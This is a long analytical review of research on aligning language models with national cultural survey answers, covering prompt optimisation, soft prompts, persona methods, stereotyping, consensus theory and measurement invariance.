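MIPROv2 with the large proposer did best for four of the five models. Compared with the hand-written prompt, it reduced the distance by 59 per cent for Llama 4 and by 19 to 25 per cent for the other three. For the fifth model, Llama 3.3, the hand-written prompt beat every optimised one. It was only slightly better than the best optimised prompt (a distance of 0.973 against 1.021, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±0.1 around each), but clearly better than MIPROv2 with the large proposer (1.350).

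In the table, all 20 optimised results beat the prompt without a country, but only eight beat the hand-written prompt, and four of those eight are for Llama 4. Eren and colleagues write that optimisation beat manual prompting in most settings, but these results support one optimiser with a capable proposer more than they support optimisation in general.

COPRO's poor results are surprising, because it can keep its starting instruction if no alternative scores better. If it had started from the hand-written prompt, it should seldom have ended up much worse. The more likely explanation is that its starting instruction, or the format DSPy puts around it, worked less well than the plain sentence about citizenship. If so, the table compares prompt formats as well as search methods. The alternatives may also have suited the training countries better than the test countries, but this is less likely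 because the search used four-fifths of the countries for training.

The search reduced the model's distance from some countries far more than from others. With MIPROv2 and the large proposer, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.289 units closer to Jordan from its default, but only 0.142 units closer to the United States. Both figures come from an analysis that combined training and test countries. Part of the difference arises because the default was much further from Jordan than from the United States.

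### Why the verdicts differ

The two teams tested different models and also measured success differently. Khan and colleagues compared every answer, while Eren and colleagues reduced ten answers to two coordinates, which can lose information. Suppose a map has a single axis, and a position on it is the average of two equally weighted answers, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the most traditional.

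| | Importance of God | National pride | Position | Distance on the map | Distance between answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Model A has exactly the same position on the map as the country, but its answers describe proud people with little interest in God, while the country's people are devout and not especially proud. Model B's answers are nearly right, but its score is worse. An optimiser that compares only positions would choose Model A's prompt.

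There are more ways for this to happen on the real map. Ten answers determine two coordinates, so there are eight independent ways to change the answers without moving the point. A model has to choose from fixed options, so it can't make all of these changes, but very different sets of answers can still end up close together. A small cultural distance can therefore occur alongside a large distance on Khan and colleagues' measure.

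The experiments also held out different data. Khan and colleagues tested prompts on questions that the search had not used, while the Los Alamos experiment tested them on new countries with the same ten questions. Suppose models give too low a figure for happiness, so the search adds the hint "most people say they are quite happy". That hint could improve the match with nearly every test country without using knowledge of any particular one. It would do little in Khan and colleagues' test unless the other 90 questions were also about happiness.

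Researchers could check how much of the gain came from such general corrections by measuring each test country's distance from the average position of the training countries, which requires no language model. A prompt that beats the model's default but not this average may only correct a default that is too secular or too self-expressive. Eren and colleagues do not report this comparison. Neighbouring countries can also be split between the training and test sets, which makes the test easier.

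Finally, the two teams judged their results by different standards. Eren and colleagues checked whether a prompt brought a model closer to a country than before, while Khan and colleagues checked whether it brought the model as close as people in different countries are to one another. Khan and colleagues' search was a clear success by Eren and colleagues' standard, because it cut the ratio by more than two-thirds. To apply the stricter standard to the map, we would divide a model's average distance, such as 1.364, by the average distance between pairs of countries.

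### How a real person would score

Khan and colleagues' standard is harder to meet than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), the dataset records the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option, not individual answers. The "human responses" in the ratio must therefore be summaries of whole countries, but Khan and colleagues do not say whether they are averages or most common answers.

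If the country figures are averages, the comparison is uneven, because a model at temperature 0 gives one answer per question, as a single respondent does. Averaging removes the disagreements among a country's people, so two countries' averages can be close together even if few people in either country give the average answer. We can estimate how a real respondent would score on the same measure.

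The estimate is our own, not Khan and colleagues'. It uses their figure of 0.114 for the spread between countries and assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 among people within a country. That assumption is reasonable, since the earlier example of a country split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four options has a standard deviation of 0.33. The number of questions cancels out of the ratio, so we can work with the typical distance on one question:

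between two countries' averages: √(2 × 0.114²) = 0.161

between a respondent and another country's average: √(0.3² + 2 × 0.114²) = 0.341

The ratio is 0.341 / 0.161, or about 2.1. A real person would therefore score slightly worse than the models did with the optimised prompt. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.35 instead of 0.3, the ratio is 1.8 or 2.4.

Now suppose a model always chooses whichever of four options is nearest to a country's average. The options are 0.333 apart, so if averages are equally likely to fall anywhere between them, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.333/√12, or 0.096. The distance from the model's answer to another country's average is √(0.096² + 2 × 0.114²), or 0.188, and the ratio is about 1.2.

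Khan and colleagues don't make clear whether they compared a model playing a Japanese person with Japan alone or with all 15 countries. The table covers both possibilities, as well as a model that gives the rounded international average for every country and one that picks options at random.

| Source of the answers | Ratio against its own country | Ratio against the other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
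| One real respondent | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| The country's exact average, rounded | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| The international average, rounded | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Random choice of option | at least 2.3 | at least 2.3 |

The estimate weakens the claim that a ratio of 1.94 is "un-humanlike", because real people would get about the same ratio and their distances would fail the shuffling test too. The estimate also shows that the measure barely distinguishes a real person, at 2.1, from a random choice of options, at 2.3 or more. A ratio near 2 could therefore come from a model that answers like a plausible individual or from one that is close to guessing.

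But even given this estimate, the result is not a success. Khan and colleagues wanted answers typical of a country, and real respondents are often untypical. A model that knew a country's average answers could have scored 1.2 or better. Even one that knew only the international average for each question would have scored 0.9. The best model's 1.38 is fairly close to what exact knowledge would allow, but the average of 1.94 is not.

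The models' errors may have another explanation, depending on what the search rewarded. In the country split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the most common answer is the first option, which is 0.33 from the average. A ratio of 1.94 implies a typical distance of 1.94 × 0.161, or 0.31. So a model that correctly gave the most common answer to such questions would look as wrong as these models did. If Khan and colleagues also used the most common answers for the human side, neither this explanation nor the allowance for rounding applies.

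The same arithmetic makes the larger ratio doubtful. With a distance of 0.161 between countries, a ratio of 6.14 implies a typical distance of 0.99 on a scale of length 1. The models would have had to choose one end of the scale on nearly every question while almost everyone in the country chose the other. Even random answers would give a much smaller distance.

One of the published figures must therefore be wrong or rest on a calculation that the paper doesn't describe. The spread between countries on these questions might be much smaller than 0.114. If the hand-written prompt did about as badly as random choice, with a typical distance of 0.4, the spread would have to be about 0.065. But then 1.94 would correspond to a distance of only 0.13, close to the best that a single choice from four options allows. Alternatively, only the hand-written prompt's score may be wrong, for example because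 some of its answers were never rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In that case, the search improved the match by much less than the reported fall from 6.14 to 1.94.

### Searching beyond readable text

DSPy can find only prompts that a language model can write. Before a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. *LLM Alignment Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues, 2024) proposed searching for these numbers directly. The resulting *soft prompt* goes in front of the question like ordinary text, but it need not correspond to any words.

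A fuller version, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025), searched for soft prompts that would give four small models the Hofstede profiles of Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. Each soft prompt was ten tokens long. Researchers usually tune soft prompts by calculating how a tiny change in each number in the prompt would affect the error. That doesn't work here, because a Hofstede score can be calculated only after the model has answered the whole questionnaire, and a tiny change usually alters none of the answers.

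Masoud and colleagues therefore used *differential evolution*, which needs only the final score. It began with seven candidate prompts. To make a new candidate, it moved an existing one towards the best so far, added a multiple of the difference between two others and mixed the result with the original. It kept the candidates with lower errors and repeated the process for up to 50 rounds. A search took an average of about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

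The error was the average gap between the model's scores and the country's on Hofstede's six dimensions. It was lower with the prompt found by the search than with a persona prompt in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. For the United States on Llama 3.1 (8B), the error fell from 21.94 to 2.86 points, and for Saudi Arabia on Llama 3.2 (3B), it fell from 37.13 to 7.74. The exception was India on Mistral-7B, where it rose from 11.55 to 15.72.

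These figures come from the same 24 questions that guided the search, because leaving some out would change what the dimensions mean. Masoud and colleagues also tested the prompts on dimensions from the World Values Survey, which the search had not used. A prompt with hand-written cultural examples had lower error than the soft prompts in 9 of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia. Most of the soft prompts' advantage therefore disappeared on this second questionnaire, although they did better at putting the scores in the right order.

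The researchers also compared 15 search settings for China and had three OpenAI models judge the resulting written answers. The judges chose between answers with and without the soft prompt, so a score of 50 out of 100 means no preference. Fourteen of the settings scored between 61.7 and 80. The setting that best matched China's Hofstede profile scored 10, so the prompt that worked best on the questionnaire made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

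The scoring may have made this easier, because the software counted any reply without a recognisable option as a 3, the middle of the scale. A soft prompt could therefore reduce the error by making the model's replies unusable on questions where a 3 happened to help. Researchers might notice an instruction with this effect in a written prompt, but they can't read a soft prompt, which is a list of numbers.

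### Steering without target answers

All these searches need survey results, from the target countries or others, to score the candidates. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DISCA that avoids this. DISCA builds its prompts from World Values Survey data about a country's people, but it doesn't use their answers to the questions on which it is tested.

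For each country, DISCA uses four personas: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person, and one that represents the whole population. The model considers a dilemma as each persona and once without a persona. Each time, DISCA records the gap between the scores of the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of the answers. It then estimates the country's answer mainly from the average gap across the personas.

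The method rests on the idea that the more the personas disagree, the less the model should move towards their average. Suppose the country's true position differs from the model's default by Δ, and each of N personas gives that position plus independent noise with variance τ². The best fraction of the average shift to apply is

γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

With a true difference of 1 and four personas, a noise variance of 1 gives a fraction of 0.8, and a variance of 4 gives 0.5. DISCA can't calculate this fraction directly because Δ is unknown. Instead, it adds a small refinement to the average and shrinks that refinement when two random searches for it disagree. It also blends each decision with a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

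Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA on the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars, with 310 dilemmas for each of 20 countries. They summarised each country's preferences in six numbers, such as how often people spare the young, and measured the distance between the model's numbers and people's. DISCA reduced this distance by 10 to 24 per cent in six open-weight models and by 3 per cent in the smallest. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the distance fell from 0.454 to 0.346. A prompt that described the country's values lowered it only to 0.452, so the form of the prompt mattered here too.

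The gains came mostly from the personas and the running average. Removing the refinement slightly improved the results in all seven models, so the part of the method based on disagreement contributed nothing to the average match. The running average is suspect because it combines dilemmas about age, species, fitness and other features. By the last dilemma it supplies 93 per cent of the score, so the model leans almost equally strongly whatever the dilemma is about. This makes the model's decisions less extreme, and Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure rewards that.

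Llama 3.3 70B's distance from people's preferences fell from 0.849 to 0.668, but the correlation between its six numbers and theirs was still −0.01. Its numbers were closer to people's overall, without reflecting which considerations matter most to them.

DISCA also brought Qwen2.5-7B's answers closer to people's on 969 questions from GlobalOpinionQA in 15 countries. The Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.367 to 0.319, while simply averaging the personas' probabilities gave 0.359. But averaging the personas' probabilities did better than DISCA on 560 questions with several options, where DISCA ran without the running average.

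Dao-Sy and colleagues tested whether DISCA needs the right country by replacing a country's personas with those of a random or a very different country. For Qwen2.5-7B, the swap raised the distance by only 0.001 to 0.003. The full method had reduced it by at least 0.067, so nearly all of the improvement remained without the right country's personas. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the wrong personas raised the distance by about 0.02, and the result was statistically clear only for the most distant country. The same swap would be a good test of the optimised prompts. If a prompt optimised for Jordan brought a model almost as close to Jordan after the country name was changed to Sweden, the search would have corrected the model's default without using any information the model has about Jordanians.

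## Whether matching answers amounts to holding a cultural perspective

Suppose a search found a prompt with which a model matched Jordan on every question in a survey, and the match disappeared when the prompt named Sweden instead. Concluding that the model had taken on a Jordanian perspective would assume that the match extends to questions nobody asked, because a perspective should produce answers to any number of questions and the survey would have tested only a few dozen. It would also assume that the model combines its answers as Jordanians do, for example by linking devotion with opposition to abortion about as strongly. And because Jordanians disagree with one another, a model that answers for many of them has to vary its answers about as much as they do.

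### Accidental matches

Even a close match may have little to do with the country. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models, none newer than 2024, answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models gave all the countries similar profiles, near the middle of most scales. India had the smallest gap between the models' answers and people's, but India is also close to the average of all the countries, so a model could match it without knowing anything about Indians. The researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

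deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (model's distance from the country)

A program that gave the global average for every country would always score 1. The models scored 1.02 for India and below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. For those 15, the program would have matched people better than the models did. The models scored 1.99 for the United States, but that may be accidental too, since many models' default answers are close to American ones.

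### From a few values to the rest

Khan and colleagues tested whether a country's scores on some of Hofstede's dimensions predict its scores on others. They divided 65 countries at random among their five models, 13 to each, and had each model complete the questionnaire as a typical person from each of its countries. They then used the K-means algorithm to group countries with similar scores on all six dimensions. They repeated this with every possible subset of the dimensions and compared each grouping with the one based on all six. They did the same with people's scores.

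They measured agreement between groupings with the *adjusted Rand index*, which counts pairs of countries that are in the same group. Suppose one grouping puts Denmark, Norway and Sweden together, and Egypt, Iraq and Jordan together. A second grouping is the same except that Denmark joins the Arab countries. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first grouping puts 6 together and the second puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. If we shuffled the countries but kept the group sizes, we would expect 6 × 7 / 15, or 2.8, shared pairs by chance. The index is

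(shared pairs − expected pairs) / (average number of pairs − expected pairs)

which gives (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0, so moving one country out of six has a large effect.

When Khan and colleagues used only a few dimensions, the index was close to what random grouping would give, but it rose above 0.8 when they used many more. They conclude that extrapolating from a few cultural dimensions is unreliable.

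However, people's data showed much the same pattern. Egyptians and Swedes certainly have cultural perspectives, but a few of their Hofstede scores do not predict the rest either. The failure is therefore partly due to the dimensions themselves. Hofstede meant them to capture different things, and some of his scales are very inconsistent measures even in people.

The high scores are no more informative, because Khan and colleagues compared groupings based on some of the six dimensions with a grouping based on all six. If the dimensions were unrelated and equally spread out, the squared distances between countries on k of them would still have a correlation of √(k/6) with the squared distances on all six, or 0.41 for one dimension, 0.71 for three and 0.91 for five. Agreement would therefore rise with the number of dimensions even if none of them predicted any other. Comparing a grouping of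 countries by three dimensions with a grouping by the other three would avoid this overlap.

Different models also answered for different countries. If one model tends to choose "agree" and another "undecided", K-means may partly group the countries by which model answered for them.

The test also doesn't measure whether a model matched any country, so it can't show whether a match with Jordan on some questions carries over to others. Prompt searches give more direct evidence. For example, the soft prompts that gave small models a country's Hofstede profile lost most of their advantage on a second questionnaire.

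### Which answers go together

Very different answers can share a position on the cultural map. A model can also match a country's average on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people rarely do, as Mistral came close to doing in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. Across the study's set-ups, those that came closer to a country's averages tended to be further from the correlations between people's answers to different questions (the two distances had a correlation of −0.39).

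The strongest correlations came from Qwen 2.5 when it answered with numbers alone. Their overall strength was 3.33, twice the human figure. A model would produce this pattern if it had learned that devout people tend to be conservative and applied that rule almost without exception.

### Individuals and their groups

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat people as individuals or as examples of a type. The study used 1,000 respondents and 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Seven models answered the questions with no information about the respondent, and again with a profile giving the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In a third condition, the models read a conversation in which a simulated user with that profile asked for career or investment advice.

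The researchers measured the match by correlating each person's answers with the model's answers for that person. They also calculated a *homogenisation rate*, the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to their social group's median answers than their own answers were. The last column of the table gives the spread of the model's answers within groups as a fraction of the spread of people's answers.

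| Model | Match, no profile | Match, profile | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation | Spread within groups, profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.485 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.037 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.573 |
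| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.565 |

In the five models where profiles improved the match, the homogenisation rate was between 55 and 83 per cent. Zhong and colleagues compare this with a human baseline of about 50 per cent and conclude that the models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with stereotypes.

The baseline of about 50 per cent is less meaningful than it looks, because it comes from comparing one member of a group with another, and each is equally likely to be closer to the centre. A forecaster who knows six facts about a stranger minimises expected error by guessing close to the group's centre, so even an ideal forecaster would have a very high rate. Zhong and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5-7B homogenised 69.4 per cent of people even though the profile worsened its match, so aiming for accuracy can't be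 the cause. But a forecaster can aim for accuracy, predict badly and still guess close to the centre.

Homogenisation is a fault only if the answers are meant to simulate a population, and the last column of the table is better evidence on that point. In six of the seven models, answers within a group varied only 49 to 75 per cent as much as people's. Five models also exaggerated the differences between groups, although models greatly underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies. The profiles named only a continent, so the study is stronger evidence of how models treat social groups than of how they treat disagreement within a country.

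Homogenisation fell in every model when a conversation replaced the profile. Zhong and colleagues suggest that conversations contain details that make a person an individual. However, GPT-5 played the users from the same profiles, so it invented any further detail about them. If the models had learned more about the real respondents, the match should have improved, but for five of the seven models it was worse on both topics than with the profile. GPT-5.1's match fell from 0.613 to 0.539 with the career conversations and 0.574 with the investment ones. Its answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the individual's. In a check with 80 real conversations, three of four models' answers also moved away from the centre, but the researchers did not measure whether the answers became more accurate.

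Training on survey answers can make models' answers for personas from different countries even more alike. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models' match with people rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the average difference between personas from different countries fell from 17.5–31.2 points to 0.5–10.6. For people, the average difference was 37.9 points.

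Even a model that gave every country's exact average would fall well short of the human figure, because two people from different countries also differ as individuals. But a difference of 0.5 points means that the trained Gemma 2 gave almost the same answers whichever country the prompt named, even though it scored slightly better on matching people in different countries.

### Consensus as evidence of culture

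Anthropological theory offers another way to study agreement within a group. An anthropologist who asks villagers to name plants may not know the right answers or which villagers are experts. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) shows how to estimate both from the villagers' answers alone. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

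The idea is that people who know the answers agree with one another, while people who guess agree only by chance. Romney and colleagues use tennis as an example: players will give more similar answers to questions about the game than non-players will. Let D be the probability that a person knows the answer to a question, which the theory calls her *cultural competence*. If she doesn't know, she picks one of L options at random. Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ agree whenever both know the answer, and otherwise with probability 1/L. The share of questions on which they agree is therefore

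m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

With true-or-false questions, L is 2 and the formula rearranges to D₁D₂ = 2m − 1. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 86 per cent of the questions, Ana and Carla on 72.5 per cent, and Ben and Carla on 70 per cent. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.81, so she knows 90 per cent of the answers. Ben knows 80 per cent and Carla 50 per cent. We can now estimate the answer key by giving Ana's answers the most weight.

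The method assumes that all respondents share one set of correct answers, that they answer independently, and that each respondent is equally competent on every question. These assumptions are plausible for questions about the names of plants but much less plausible for questions about abortion, where a country may have no shared answer and the disagreement may itself be an important part of its culture.

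Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied a version of the theory to ten countries and 12 areas of the World Values Survey. For each country, ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B, answered under six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers. The researchers derived one consensus from these and another from people's answers, then calculated the share of questions on which the two matched after rounding. They also measured the strength of each consensus as the share of variation in the agreement between respondents that a single factor explains. In the table, a positive difference means the models' consensus was stronger than people's. The first figure in each cell is for five ethnically diverse countries, such as Malaysia and Peru, and the second is for five more homogeneous ones, such as Japan and Greece.

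| Area | Same consensus answer | Difference in strength of consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious values | 1.00 / 0.80 | +0.167 / +0.176 |
| Corruption | 0.80 / 0.88 | +0.228 / +0.121 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 / 0.48 | +0.202 / +0.150 |
| Economic values | 0.28 / 0.32 | +0.139 / +0.082 |
| Well-being | 0.44 / 0.36 | −0.031 / −0.305 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but agreed with one another more strongly than people did. On science and the economy, the models also agreed strongly, but mostly on answers that differed from people's. The models' consensus was stronger than people's in 10 of the 12 areas for the diverse countries and in 8 for the homogeneous ones.

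Some of these differences come from the questions. The well-being items asked how often the respondent's family had gone without food, medicine or shelter. The answers are facts about a household, not shared beliefs, so weak consensus on them doesn't indicate that a cultural perspective is missing. The science questions used a ten-point scale and the corruption questions a four-point one, so rounded answers are more likely to match on corruption.

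The strength of the models' consensus is also hard to compare with people's. Most of the prompts asked how "someone from" the country would answer, and the models ran at temperature 0, so 60 forecasts of a typical Peruvian should agree more than 60 Peruvians do. Agreement implies knowledge only when answers are independent, and these weren't, because six came from each model and the models had probably learned from much of the same text. On science, for example, the models agreed with one another but were mostly wrong about people.

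Models sometimes had higher competence scores than the average person from the country. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this shows only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's, not that the models knew the culture better. Similarly, someone who has memorised the rules of tennis but never played might outscore many players on a test of the rules. Whether that lack of experience matters depends on what we think a perspective is.

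### A perspective as a pattern

One view is that a perspective is just a reliable pattern of answers and behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar account of belief, in which a system believes something if attributing that belief to it reliably predicts what it does. Romney and colleagues quote the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who argued that culture is what people have to learn and so must consist of knowledge in a broad sense. They also describe fieldwork by James Boster, who walked people through gardens and asked them to name varieties of manioc, a root crop. The people who agreed most with others also agreed most with their own earlier answers, and Boster took this as evidence that agreement reflects knowledge.

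On this view, a model could in principle have a Jordanian perspective, but matching survey answers is not enough. The pattern has to be reliable, and Nguyen and Ahmad argue that researchers should establish this before treating a model's position on the cultural map as a cultural attribute. The pattern also has to include behaviour. Eren and colleagues call their survey questions a proxy for cultural alignment and leave open whether the improvement from their prompts extends beyond questionnaires.

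On this view, evidence that would support attributing a perspective to a model includes a match that carries over to new questions and practical tasks, with human-like correlations and disagreement. The match would also have to hold when the wording changes in ways that don't matter to Jordanians. The results on correlations, spread and consensus count against most of the models tested, though many of those models were small or are now old.

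*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that survey comparisons imply a model can handle one culture at best. This is a fair criticism of assigning a model a single position based on its default answers. It applies less to comparisons that use persona prompts, since a model could match Jordan's answers under one prompt and Sweden's under another. On the pattern view, such a model would have a Jordanian perspective only while the Jordanian prompt was in place, which is a weaker claim than we usually make when we say a person has a cultural perspective.

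### Reasons, practice and membership

Many anthropologists would say that survey answers leave out what matters most. *Culture in the Code* (2026) explains their objection with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A wink and an involuntary twitch are the same quick eyelid movement, and only someone who knows the intention and the social convention can distinguish them. Ryle called an account that includes this meaning a *thick description*, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the idea central to his work. In one of Geertz's cases, the owners of two fighting cocks bet large sums at even odds although one bird was plainly weaker. The bet looks economically foolish, but Geertz explained it by the status and loyalties at stake.

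The same survey answer can mean different things. Two people may both say that religion is very important, one out of faith and the other out of loyalty to family. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that a model could be 90 per cent accurate on cultural questions without adequately reflecting a culture's depth. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) goes further, arguing that key aspects of culture can't be represented without thick description.

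If a perspective requires reasons, researchers can test for them. *CURE* (2025) places norms in realistic situations and scores a model's reasoning as well as its answer. But a model could have learned a good explanation from text along with the answer. A harder test would change a situation so that the usual reason no longer applied. Suppose guests are expected to accept food because refusing insults the host, but a host has quietly asked one guest to refuse so that there will be enough for the children. Someone who understands the custom will see that refusing is now polite, while a model that had learned only the rule would tell the guest to eat.

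A defender of the pattern view can accept this test, because the answers to altered situations are part of the pattern. The two sides would then agree on what evidence to collect, and a model that passed would satisfy both, unless one side held that a perspective also requires taking part in a culture's practices or belonging to it. Anthropologists often live with a community for one to three years, and may come to predict its members' answers and explain their reasons without becoming members. A model that passed every test might also do this without being a member. Someone who thinks membership is essential would need other evidence, such as whether members hold the model to their norms and whether it has anything to lose by breaking them.

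## What failed matching means for comparing models across cultures

Researchers often claim that models lean Western, that one model is closer to Egypt than another, that a model is more Chinese than American, or that its answers can stand in for a survey. Few such comparisons depend on whether a model can hold a cultural perspective. Unstable answers, poor generalization to new questions and variation unlike that among people weaken some of these claims much more than others.

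### Which claims hold up

The models' shared lean towards self-expression is the finding that holds up best, because it depends only on their rough positions. With a neutral tone, Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) on the cultural map, close to the earlier GPT models' average of (3.35, 0.50). The ten models they could place scored between 0.88 and 6.05 on the self-expression axis, and most were far enough above the average respondent that a change of tone would not move them below it. On the secular axis, the models ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B. Since they share no common position on that axis, "Western" only loosely describes what they have in common.

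Ranking models by their closeness to one country is riskier because the gaps are often small. If one model is 1.4 units from Egypt and another is 1.6, their order could reverse with a change of tone, a different measure of distance, or a model's habit of choosing the last option, if that happens to suit Egypt's answers. Rankings are safer at the two ends, where the gaps are larger.

Calling a model "more Chinese" implies that the difference will show up outside the questionnaire, but the evidence for this is poor. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes STONIC, a test that measures the same values in several ways. Across 14 models, the median rank correlation between a model's values on a questionnaire and in its free responses to everyday situations was 0.04. A model's cultural label would therefore often depend on which of these two measures a researcher used.

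Replacing survey respondents is the most demanding use of a model, because researchers use survey data for its spread and correlations as well as its averages. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work and organisational change. The best model scored 0.81 on overall similarity to the human data. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that imitates the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82, although the researchers had fitted it to other employees. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

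The mismatch distorts analyses of the data. A formula trained on the models' answers predicted real employees' outcomes worse than guessing the average for everyone (an R² of −0.14), while one trained on people's answers explained 28 per cent of the variation. The models' answers also produced significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data had none.

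The models did better on the direction of effects. Changing the employee's role in the profile moved their answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, and the real difference was 0.46. A researcher might reasonably use a model to guess the direction of an effect before paying for a survey. Some of these figures may change, because *Probable but Not Valid* corrected the scoring of an audit that may be this one.

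### When the same answer means different things

Even a perfectly stable answer may mean one thing from a person and another from a model. Social scientists face the same problem when they compare countries. The cultural map is based partly on a question about signing petitions. Suppose two women value self-expression equally, but one lives where petitions are routine and the other lives where signing one can get her fired. The second woman will probably score lower on this question, and a researcher who interprets both answers the same way will conclude that she values self-expression less.

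Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe such cases with the formula

X = α + λξ + ε

where X is the answer and ξ is the value or trait that the question should measure. The loading λ gives the strength of the link between them, the intercept α is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε is noise. Suppose that willingness to sign petitions, on a ten-point scale, follows 6 + 2ξ in the first country and 4 + 2ξ in the second. Two people with ξ = 1 will answer 8 and 6. If we apply the first country's formula to the second woman's answer, we get (6 − 6)/2, or zero, and miss her commitment to self-expression entirely.

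A test has *measurement invariance* if this can't happen. Formally, for every group g,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, people with the same value of ξ give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to.

Researchers usually test weaker conditions in turn. *Configural* invariance requires the same questions to belong together in each group. *Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings, and *scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts. The petition question passes the metric test, because its loading is 2 in both countries, but fails the scalar one. We could use it to compare people within either country, but not to compare the countries' averages. Measuring the distance between a model and a country also compares averages, so it needs scalar invariance.

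There are good reasons to doubt that this condition holds for a language model. A model can't sign a petition in the ordinary sense, so its answer to a question about signing one must mean something else, perhaps a prediction of what a person would say. A tendency to choose high numbers would also raise its intercept on every numbered question.

### Tests on personality questionnaires

The most direct tests of invariance between people and models use personality questionnaires. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with 1,015,342 people who had taken a 50-item test online. They reversed the scores on reverse-worded items and subtracted the average for those items from the average for the rest. On a five-point scale, the difference was about zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5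 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This difference is exactly twice the bias that Meyer and colleagues later calculated, so GPT-4's 0.6 corresponds to 0.3 on their measure. GPT-4's score was higher than 89 per cent of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

Sühr and Samadi's team then had the models answer a newer questionnaire as 100 different personas. When people answer it, its 60 items fall into five clear groups, one for each major personality trait. None of the three models' answers reproduced those groups.

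In the 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues examine one item from that questionnaire, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In people, its loading on open-mindedness is 0.60, so the trait explains about 36 per cent of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation.

That example is weaker than it looks. Running one model 100 times is more like giving one person the test 100 times than giving it to 100 people, and one person's answers might not form the five groups either. The persona experiment is fairer because the personas should differ in personality. Meyer and colleagues' comparison of 56 models avoids the problem by treating each model as one respondent.

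Other results are more mixed. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found stronger signs of the expected structure in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, though it also suggested building tests specifically for models. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) tested a questionnaire about study habits on five models. They scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on the comparative fit index, where 1 means the expected structure fits perfectly and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

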